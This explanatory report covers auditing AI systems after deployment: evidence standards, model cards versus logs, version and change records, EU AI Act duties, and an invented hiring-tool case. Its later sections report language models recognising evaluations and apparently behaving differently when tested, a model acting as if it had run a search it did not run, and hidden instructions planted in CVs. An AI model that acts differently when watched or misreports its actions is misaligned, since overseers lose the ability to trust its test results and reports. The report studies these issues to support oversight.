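# Documentation and evidence for auditing AI systems after deployment

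## What an audit is and what counts as evidence

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone independent of the work gathers evidence and compares it with a stated rule or claim. Some of the evidence comes from developers' tests and descriptions of the system before release. Other evidence comes from after release, and includes system logs, records of engineers' changes, cases where staff overruled the system, and customer complaints. To find out how the system behaved at a particular time, an auditor needs records from that time and some reason to trust them.

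Tests before release are common and useful. However, developers mostly run them in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI systems also often give different outputs for the same input, so one good result does not guarantee that the next will be good.

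Take an invented case. A software company sells a tool that screens job applications. Before the launch on 1 March, the company tested the tool on 5,000 past applications. On 10 June it released an update. An employer puts 40,000 applications a year through the tool, which recommends rejecting 30,000 of them, and a recruiter confirms or reverses each rejection. An auditor would want to know:

1. Which version of the tool, with which settings, screened a given application?
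2. What information did the tool receive about the applicant, and what did it recommend?
3. Did a recruiter really review each rejection, and how often did recruiters reverse one?
4. When the tool went wrong, who noticed, and what did they do about it?

An auditor cannot answer any of these questions from the test on 5,000 past applications, which covered only the original version of the tool. If applications arrive evenly through the year, that version handles about 11,000 of them before 10 June, and the updated version handles the other 29,000 in the first year.

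### The definition of an audit

The usual definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far the organisation under audit meets the audit criteria. This edition, ISO 19011:2026, kept the core of the definition from the 2018 edition it replaced. The 2018 wording also appears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on how AI systems should log events (ISO/IEC DIS 24970). The draft also defines "auditability" as the capability of collecting and making available the evidence about a system's operation and use that an audit needs. A tool that works well may still have very little auditability if it keeps no log of its recommendations.

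ISO wrote its auditing guidelines for management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Auditors may apply them to other subjects, provided they consider what special competence the work requires. For the job-application tool, the audit team probably needs someone who can read the logs and someone who understands hiring.

Independence is a matter of degree. ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they audit "wherever practicable", and concedes that a small organisation's internal auditors may fall short of this. Auditors sort audits by who carries them out:

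- In a **first-party** audit, an organisation examines itself, or pays someone to do so on its behalf. The software company's internal audit team might check whether engineers followed the procedure for the June update.
- In a **second-party** audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer. The employer might audit the software company before renewing the contract.
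- In a **third-party** audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency.

Third-party auditors have the least reason to please the organisation they audit, but they also start out knowing the least about it. They depend on what they can get access to, whereas an internal auditor can often ask colleagues directly.

### Evaluation, monitoring, inspection and certification

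People use several neighbouring words loosely, and sometimes as synonyms for "audit".

An evaluation measures what a system does, such as how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters. The software company's test before launch was an evaluation. The evaluator doesn't have to be independent, and the result can be a number with no rule to compare it to. An auditor can use that number as evidence or commission a new evaluation.

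Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. ISO/IEC define it as ongoing observation and assessment of a system's behaviour, outputs and context, by automated tools or people, to detect relevant events. Rao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any type of measurement after deployment. In either sense, the organisation that runs the system normally does its own monitoring, and an auditor later checks whether it worked.

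In product regulation, inspection is one way an outside body may check that a product meets requirements, alongside testing and certification. Inspection can also mean a visit from officials with legal powers. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's 2024 AI Act, lets officials of the European Commission's AI Office enter the business premises of companies the office supervises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Few auditors can do any of that, and if a company refuses a request, an auditor can usually only report the refusal.

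Certification is a body's decision to attest that a product, or an organisation's way of working, meets a standard. That decision is often based on an audit. A certificate for the software company's management system would not show that the tool treated any particular applicant correctly.

### Criteria, claims and evidence

An audit criterion is a requirement that the auditor compares the evidence against. It may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. A claim is a statement about the system that somebody presents as true, such as an employer's statement that a recruiter reviews every rejected job application. An auditor can also use a company's public claim as a criterion.

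Some criteria are too vague to audit. An auditor cannot check whether "the tool is fair" until someone decides which groups of applicants to compare, which outcome to count and how large a difference to tolerate. This problem is widespread in AI. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that they had no standard for judging their monitoring.

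ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. A manager's recollection that "we looked into those complaints in the summer" counts as evidence only if the auditor can check it, for example against dated emails. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach findings of conformity or nonconformity, then draws a conclusion that takes into account all the findings and the purpose of the audit. One rejection that no recruiter reviewed is enough for a finding against the claim that recruiters review every rejection. In the conclusion, the auditor judges whether human review at this employer works overall.

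### Is there enough evidence, and is it the right kind?

Auditors judge evidence by its sufficiency and appropriateness, two tests that financial auditing has developed in the most detail. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more when the risk of a wrong conclusion is higher, and the amount also depends on the level of assurance, meaning how confident the audit is supposed to make its readers. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which covers its relevance and reliability, and collecting more unreliable evidence does not make it reliable.

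Auditors rarely look at everything. ISO generally expects evidence to come from samples, because an audit has limited time and money. It also closely links the choice of sample to the confidence the conclusion deserves. With 30,000 rejections a year, a person can read only a small fraction of the files.

*AS 1105* is the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under the standard, the relevance of evidence depends on the design of the audit procedure, its timing and the level of detail. All three also apply to auditing the hiring tool.

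The design of a test is easier to get wrong than the timing or detail of the evidence. Suppose the auditor wants to test the claim that recruiters review every rejection. A sample from the file of completed reviews cannot reveal rejections that nobody reviewed, so the auditor has to start from a list of all rejections and look for a review of each one. Timing matters too, since a test from February is weak evidence about the tool in July, after the update. The evidence also has to be as detailed as the claim, so an accuracy figure for all applicants together does not bear on a claim about applicants over 50.

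### Ranking the sources

The reliability of evidence depends mostly on where it comes from and how the auditor got it. The table ranks four sources from weakest to strongest, using the example of a claim that a recruiter reviews every rejection.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by the company | The head of recruitment tells the auditor that it happens | The speaker may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer |
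| A document the company wrote | A written procedure, or a monthly report on reviews | A procedure describes what staff should do; the writer of a report chooses what goes in |
| A record its systems made automatically | A log entry with the time of each confirmation or reversal | The company controls the software; a click does not prove that anyone read the application |
| Something the auditor observed or repeated | The auditor watches recruiters work, or recounts the reviews from the log | Observation covers only a few days and may change how people behave; a recount inherits any gaps in the log |

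This is a rule of thumb, and the PCAOB likewise qualifies its own rules on reliability with the words "in general". One of those rules covers a source that the table leaves out. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider who is independent of the company is usually more reliable than evidence from the company's internal sources alone. For example, an auditor can check an employer's log against a rejection email in an applicant's inbox.

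Outside evidence loses some of this advantage when the company handles it before the auditor does. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from an association of US accountants, auditors must now evaluate the reliability of external information that a company gives them in electronic form. The rule covers financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. It applies to financial audits, but the same concern arises if the employer gives the auditor a spreadsheet and says it came from the software company, because someone could have edited it first.

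An auditor's own tests, which are at the top of the ranking, need special care with AI. An auditor who runs an old application through the tool again may be testing a different version from the one that made the decision. Even the right version may give a different output because its outputs vary between runs, so a mismatch does not prove that the log is wrong. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so such models may behave differently in a test. A good log from 3 May can therefore be better evidence of what the tool recommended that day than a test the auditor runs later.

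### What "deployed" means

Rao and colleagues say the post-deployment period begins once an AI system is in "at least partial working operation". The word "partial" matters because few systems go from the laboratory to full use in one day. If the employer had tried the tool on real applicants in a single office in February, the tool would already have been in partial operation, and an auditor would want the February records as well. A silent trial, in which the tool scores real applications but recruiters never see the scores, is harder to classify because it runs on live data without affecting anyone's application.

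EU law defines the start of deployment differently. The AI Act uses the term "putting into service", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use. This includes a tool that a company builds for its own recruiters and never sells, but excludes a temporary test in real-world conditions if the test meets certain legal requirements. The February trial could therefore fall after deployment in the NIST sense and before it in the legal sense. An auditor has to state which meaning applies and the date from which the audit covers the records.

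### Provider and deployer

In the AI Act's terms, the software company in the example is the provider and the employer is the deployer. According to the European Commission's page, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for payment. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that commissioned its own tool and used it under its own name would be both.

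When two organisations fill these roles, each holds some of the records. The provider knows what changed on 10 June and has the test results. The deployer has the applications, the recruiters' decisions and the complaints from applicants. Either may hold the logs, depending on whose servers run the tool. If the provider built the tool on another company's model, a third organisation knows when that model changed. To find out whether the June update led to more wrongful rejections, an auditor needs the date and content of the update from the provider and the outcomes from the deployer.

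Rao and colleagues found complaints, both in the research literature and among practitioners, that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer often does not learn how customers use its model unless they share that information. Sharing can also conflict with the law, because activity logs may contain personal data, and with companies' privacy promises to their customers. The AI Act reflects this split in information. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, including data that deployers may supply.

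### When the EU's duties begin

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's heaviest duties, which fall on "high-risk" systems. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, sets two later dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes AI in employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms, so the earlier date applies to the job-application tool. A system already on the market or in service before its date comes under the Act's rules only if its design changes significantly from then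 on, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the tool was launched before 2 December 2027, whether the duties apply could depend on whether a later update significantly changed its design, and an auditor could settle that only from a record of what the update changed.

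## How development assessments differ from records of operation

When the job-application tool goes live on 1 March, the software company already has a description of the training data, a report of the test on 5,000 past applications and an account of the tool's limits. These documents are development assessments, which describe a system, or predict how it will behave, before release. An operational record is made while the system is in use and shows what ran, what happened or what somebody did about it. Auditors need both, and they make a mistake when they accept a development assessment in place of an operational record.

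### What the development documents contain

Developers use a handful of standard formats, which overlap a good deal.

- In a datasheet, the developer describes a set of data: where it came from, how people selected, labelled and cleaned it, and what it covers.
- A model card is a short summary of one model, with its intended uses, its test results and its known limits.
- A system card is usually longer, and covers the model together with the safeguards around it. Large AI companies publish system cards with their major releases and include the results of safety tests.
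- A test report gives the results of particular tests on a particular version. In a red-team report, the testers have played the attacker, and they list what they tried and how the system responded.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

The claims become broader down the list. A datasheet for the job-application tool could be wrong only about the data, while a safety case could also be wrong about the tests, the way recruiters work, or the reasoning that connects all of these.

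The EU's AI Act collects most of this material in one file, the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which lists the required contents, the provider of a high-risk system must describe its intended purpose, version, main design choices, training data (in datasheets, where relevant), the human oversight it needs, and its expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible, so an auditor knows whom to ask. The provider must prepare the file before the system goes on the market. Small and mid-sized firms may supply the contents on a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

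Two of Annex IV's nine items extend beyond the system's release. The provider must describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime and how it will evaluate performance after release, including a monitoring plan. The list does not require the results of that monitoring.

### Four points of contrast

| | Development assessment | Operational record |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | A version of the system and how it should behave | What the system did, or what people did about it |
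| When, and by whom | Before release, by the developer or testers it hires | During use, by the system's software or by staff of the provider or deployer |
| Which inputs it covers | Those the testers chose | Those that arrived, if someone kept them |
| What could prove it wrong | A repeat of the test; for a prediction, later events | Another trace of the same event |

A test report mostly describes the past. If a hiring tool agreed with experienced recruiters on most of 5,000 applications in February, nothing that happens in July can make that false. But readers also use the report to forecast how the tool will perform, and that forecast can turn out false, though the company may never have put it in writing. A log entry can be checked more directly, for instance against the email that the applicant received.

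A big advantage of development tests is that testers don't have to wait for cases to arise. They can try a hiring system on 200 CVs with long career breaks in an afternoon, whereas an auditor with a log has only the people who happened to apply. Tests therefore often provide better evidence about rare or dangerous situations.

Professional auditors ask for evidence from both development and operation. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a list from the accounting firm PwC that includes test results from development and from the period under audit. Another commenter wanted deployers to record "what changes were made between development and deployment".

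### The argument from a good test to good behaviour

Anyone who relies on a good test result is making an argument, though people seldom write it out. The tool did well in the test before launch. For it to follow that the tool treats applicants well in July, four more things have to be true:

1. The system in use is the one the company tested.
2. The applications that arrive resemble the ones in the test.
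3. The system behaves the same when nobody is testing it.
4. The safeguards in the documents are on, and they work.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. All four concern the period when the system is in use, so an auditor cannot confirm them from the development documents alone.

### Is it the same system?

After the update of 10 June, the old test result no longer applies directly unless the company repeated the test. An auditor can compare the version in the test report with the change records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stricter check for developers of the most advanced models, which is to verify cryptographically that the deployed model is identical to the one the company tested for safety.

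The same model may behave differently if the software around it differs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at OpenAI, as described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replays with how often it misbehaved after release.

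For GPT-5.4, the estimate from replays was far too low for one fault, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error apparently came from mismatches between the replay software and the live service. Without those mismatches, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An auditor therefore needs a record of the whole configuration, meaning everything that determines the system's behaviour at a given time, including its instructions, tools and serving software as well as the model.

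### Are the inputs alike?

The 5,000 test applications came from the past, so the test becomes weaker evidence if the employer starts hiring for new kinds of job or applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. An auditor can check for such changes by comparing the applications in the log with those in the test, and good monitoring will already have measured any change.

Test inputs may also differ from real ones on purpose. OpenAI's system cards include results on prompts that the company chose because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. For these, the system-card tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance, and the replays did so 92% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better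 overall than a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same. The system-card prompts remain useful for finding out what a model does under pressure, but they do not reliably predict how often it will misbehave.

### Sepsis prediction: the developer's figures and the hospitals'

Some of the clearest measurements of the gap between developers' tests and field performance come from hospitals. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, offers a model that scores each patient every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

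Researchers at the University of Michigan checked that figure in a 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the AUROC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Michigan study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

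Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The four premises presuppose that the test measured the right thing, so an auditor has to establish whether it did before comparing any numbers.

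Other studies support the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the sepsis model, including the Michigan one, and got an AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's figure either. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also performed worse than the company reported. Its model for patients who deteriorate on the ward scored 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80.

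Developers' figures sometimes hold up in use. In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals could adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported.

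A hospital still needs its own data to find its alert threshold and false-alarm rate. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of the encounters the model flagged did not involve sepsis. On Epic's advice, the study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

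### Does the system behave the same when nobody is testing it?

A simple statistical model, such as the regression formula Epic used for its first sepsis model, gives the same score for the same inputs whether or not it is being tested. Large language models, however, can pick up cues that they are being tested and may respond differently. If the job-application tool uses one, its good result before launch could partly reflect how it behaves in tests rather than in use.

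*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The real transcripts came from public sources, so the scores might differ on a company's private traffic.

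Williams and colleagues, who had access to private traffic, found starker results. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave any differently during one. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, but they cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals related to recognising tests, and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend,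 because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks are so high-stakes that a model might suspect a test even when the task is real. If the same tasks come up in use, the model will be suspicious there too, so the test remains a reasonable guide to its behaviour in use.

Auditors can use logs of real use to partly check whether a model behaves differently in tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the language model Beam compared how often the model mentioned being in a test during safety tests and on prompts from real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The developer also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. I therefore expect an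 auditor to learn more by comparing how often a fault occurs in tests and in similar logged cases than by counting such remarks.

### Are the safeguards on, and do they work?

The documents for the job-application tool may describe a filter that removes applicants' ages and a recruiter who reviews every rejection. Gomez and colleagues separate two questions that auditors ask about any safeguard: whether its design is sound, and whether it operates in practice. Development documents mainly help auditors answer the first question.

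Safeguards often fail for ordinary reasons. An engineer may turn off a filter that is slowing the service down and forget to turn it back on. With 30,000 rejections a year, recruiters have about 120 to review every working day, and a tired recruiter may confirm the whole list without reading it. Hospitals face a similar risk when most sepsis alerts are false, because staff start to ignore them.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. A system could pass that check even if its operators had never used the override. To find out whether a safeguard works in a recruitment filter, for example, an auditor needs the history of the filter's settings, a log of what it removed, and records of when recruiters confirmed or reversed its decisions. Gomez and colleagues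 recommend investigating near misses, in which a system detected and blocked an attack.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A monitoring plan from February covers the period of use but is still a development assessment because it sets out what the company intends to do. If the plan includes a monthly accuracy check, only the results for June and July can show that anyone carried it out.

A silent trial is harder to classify as either a development assessment or a record of operation. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example. The system analysed real X-rays, but radiologists could not see its outputs, which the researchers reviewed afterwards. Those outputs are good evidence of how the system handles real inputs, but not of human review, since radiologists had no outputs to accept or overrule.

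The researchers then used the findings to help choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case, so records from live data became evidence in a development document. If the settings changed, the trial covered a different configuration from the one radiologists would later use. An auditor should also read the trial's protocol before relying on its results. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and what they measure.

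Testers who red-team a system after release still choose the inputs. If they attack the live tool in July, their report is evidence of whether that month's safeguards stopped those attacks. It does not show how often real applicants try the same tricks, such as hiding instructions to the tool in white text on a CV. OpenAI's replays, by contrast, are forecasts made before release, but they use messages that real users wrote. An auditor therefore learns more from where the inputs came from and whether anybody acted on the outputs than from the date on a document.

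### Why not keep the documents up to date?

A provider might object that separate records are unnecessary if it keeps its development documents current, as Article 11 requires for high-risk systems. This is partly right. If the software company repeats its test on the June version and revises the report, the auditor no longer has to rely on a test of the wrong version. A careful list of changes, which Annex IV also requires, can serve as an operational record.

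But a revised model card still describes the system in general, while an applicant whom the employer rejected on 3 May wants to know about that one decision. Revision can also destroy evidence if the company doesn't keep earlier versions. An auditor who finds an August model card in September cannot tell from it what the company believed in June. Revising also takes work, and Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked how to keep documentation up to date when systems change quickly.

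A recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for systems that can automatically log events throughout their lifetime, in addition to up-to-date technical documentation. Buscemi and colleagues also treat technical documentation and record keeping as separate requirements.

Updating a model card also depends on operational records, because the software company cannot know that the card's accuracy figure is out of date until somebody measures the tool's accuracy in use.

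## Records of which system was running and what changed

Before relying on an accuracy figure for the job-application tool, an auditor has to find out when the configuration described by the figure was running and which employers used it. The auditor can rarely tell either from the name of the tool or the model inside it.

### Why a name is not enough

Many model names stay the same when the model behind them changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases under that identifier over nineteen months.

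An alias is a model name that can point to different versions over time. A snapshot identifier, which often contains a date, should refer to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented one that customers could "pin", or keep using after the alias moved to another version. Two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

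A snapshot identifier covers only part of the system. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not. In three incidents in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X received a version with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the explanations given at the time were rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

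### The parts to record

For a tool built on a language model, the record of a configuration should cover:

- the exact version of the model, and its numerical precision, since hosts often store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money (quantisation)
- the full text of the instructions
- the filters on inputs and outputs, and whether they are on
- the tools and data sources that the model can use
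- thresholds, such as the score below which the tool recommends rejection
- sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies
- the serving software and hardware, with the rules that route each request to a server.

The employer may control some of these parts, such as the threshold, and a hosting company others, such as the servers.

### Version register, change record and deployment record

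A **version register** lists every release of the system and its parts. A **change record** describes one change, the reasons for it, and the tests that followed. A **deployment record** shows which release was live for which users, and during what period.

Companies sometimes keep only a version register and a change record, and assume that every approved release went live on schedule. Suppose a customer dislikes the June update and has the software company undo it on 12 June. The version register still lists the new release, and the change record still contains its approval. Only a deployment record would show that the customer went back to the old release.

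### Reconstructing 9 June and 11 June

Suppose the job-application tool uses a language model to score each application out of 100. The auditor first looks up which release served the employer on each date, then finds the parts of that release in the version register. Some parts are outside the release, so the auditor has to ask whoever controls them for a dated history of settings. The result might look like this:

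| Part | 9 June | 11 June | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the tool | 1.0 | 1.1 | Software company's deployment record |
| Language model | January snapshot | May snapshot | Software company's version register |
| Instructions | Original text | New paragraph on career breaks | Software company's version register |
| Filter that removes ages | On | On | Software company's settings history |
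| Rejection threshold | 60 | 60 | Employer's settings history |
| Serving software | 4.2 | 4.3 | Hosting company's maintenance record |

The software company's change record would probably leave out the last row, which shows a change the hosting company made on 10 June. The update happened on the same day, so if the tool's recommendations then shifted, the auditor could not attribute the whole shift to the update.

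The auditor should then compare the table with log entries from both days. If an entry from 11 June lists release 1.0, either the deployment record is wrong or the update had not yet reached every server. The day of the update is the hardest to reconstruct because, without the time of the switch, nobody can tell which release screened each application from 10 June. About 110 applications arrive on an average day.

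### What a good change record contains

The common update description "improvements and bug fixes" is nearly useless to an auditor. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US government agencies keep a log for each AI system showing whether anyone retrained it, changed its data sources or altered the processing of the model's inputs or outputs, and why. It also proposes that agencies document who can authorise changes.

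For the update of 10 June, a good record would answer six questions:

1. **What changed?** The model snapshot and the instructions, with the old and new text.
2. **Why?** Recruiters had complained that the tool undervalued people returning from career breaks.
3. **Who approved it?** A named manager with authority to do so, on a date before the release.
4. **What did the company retest?** The 5,000 past applications, with results for each group of applicants.
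5. **When did it reach which users?** The time of the switch for each employer.
6. **How could the company reverse it?** By restoring release 1.0, which it keeps ready, on the order of a named person.

The retest should measure changes in individual outcomes as well as accuracy. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, recommends running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring the share for which the outcome differs. Suppose 150 of the 5,000 applications get a different recommendation, 75 changing from rejection to acceptance and 75 from acceptance to rejection. The rejection rate stays the same, but the update has changed the recommendation for 3% of applicants. At that rate, it would affect about 870 of the 29,000 people who apply in the rest of the first year.

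The measure identifies cases for somebody to review, not necessarily faults, since some of those 150 people may now be getting the right recommendation. It doesn't detect changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a worse explanation for a rejection. If the tool's outputs vary from run to run, some of the 150 recommendations would have changed even without the update, so the company should also run the old version twice and count how many recommendations differ.

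### Substantial modification in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before release. The provider needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer, according to the text of the Act in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

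The Act is not entirely consistent about how much proof this takes. Its definition covers changes by which compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses the broader "may affect" and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. If nobody retested the system after an update, an auditor cannot show that the update affected compliance, but can often show that it might have. Recitals help interpret a law but are not binding, so the definition carries more weight.

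The rule does not apply to changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. If the software company's assessment had covered quarterly retraining within stated limits on data and accuracy, retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification. The same is true of changes to a system that keeps learning in use, if the provider determined and assessed them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. The exception would be meaningless if the plan were vague enough to cover any improvement. To check whether the exception applies, an auditor needs the plan, with a reliable date, as well as the record of the change.

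The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification as of June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard from May 2026, has a clause on logging events that may indicate a substantial modification. The draft also links traceability to whether the logs allow an authority or provider to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market.

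A different test applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, describes Commission guidelines under which a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that this mostly concerns further training. A new system prompt requires no training but can change behaviour a great deal. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has discussed measuring the change in behaviour by comparing a model's capabilities or its individual answers before and after modification.

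### When are two systems the same system?

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that these rules rest on a philosophical judgement about identity. The Act uses the conformity assessment, monitoring and the concept of substantial modification to decide whether a system remains the same over time. But for high-risk systems outside the EU's product laws, it has no test for whether two systems running at the same time are the same.

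Auditors face that second problem often. If the software company sells the tool to two employers, who set different thresholds and use different instructions, does a fault at one call for a correction at the other? Ferrario would compare three things:

- the intended purpose
- the "trustworthiness profile", meaning the commitments on accuracy, fairness, safety and so on that define proper functioning, with the ways of measuring them
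- the "trustworthiness level", meaning how well each system currently meets those commitments.

Two systems, or one system before and after an update, count as the same only if all three match. Otherwise, evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Ferrario proposes combining the measurements into a single level with a few broad steps, so that a small dip in accuracy does not trigger a costly reassessment. Abraham and Bucknall, by contrast, would have providers disclose any change to components such as instructions, filters or routing within a fixed time, even if behaviour had not measurably changed. They would reserve full re-evaluation for large shifts in what the system can do or refuses to do.

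For an audit, a record of each component is a safer starting point than a combined score, which could stay level while fairness fell and accuracy rose, depending on the weights. Ferrario acknowledges that the weights depend on the context and the designer, and wants providers to declare and justify them. The paper offers a way of thinking about identity rather than a tested procedure. Its most useful idea for auditors is that anyone who applies evidence from one system to another should give a reason.

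### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

An auditor with access to the files can check whether the model on the live server is the one that was tested by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from each file. Changing even one digit of a file almost certainly changes its hash, so matching hashes indicate that the files are identical. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by such a hash, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies in their sample. None of the nine model developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the same model as in the published safety evaluation.

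A matching hash doesn't show whether instructions, filters or routing outside the hashed files have changed. The auditor also has to calculate the hash on the live server, or trust whoever did. Saving the same model in another file format changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model itself changed.

When the files are out of reach, an auditor can compare outputs statistically. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers, plus the auditor's own copy of the model that the host claims to run. The auditor sends about 200 prompts and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

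score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The claimed model would rarely write an answer that scores above 3. Honest hosts differ in temperature and other settings, which tends to shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers still above 3 and compares that count with a limit derived from honest settings.

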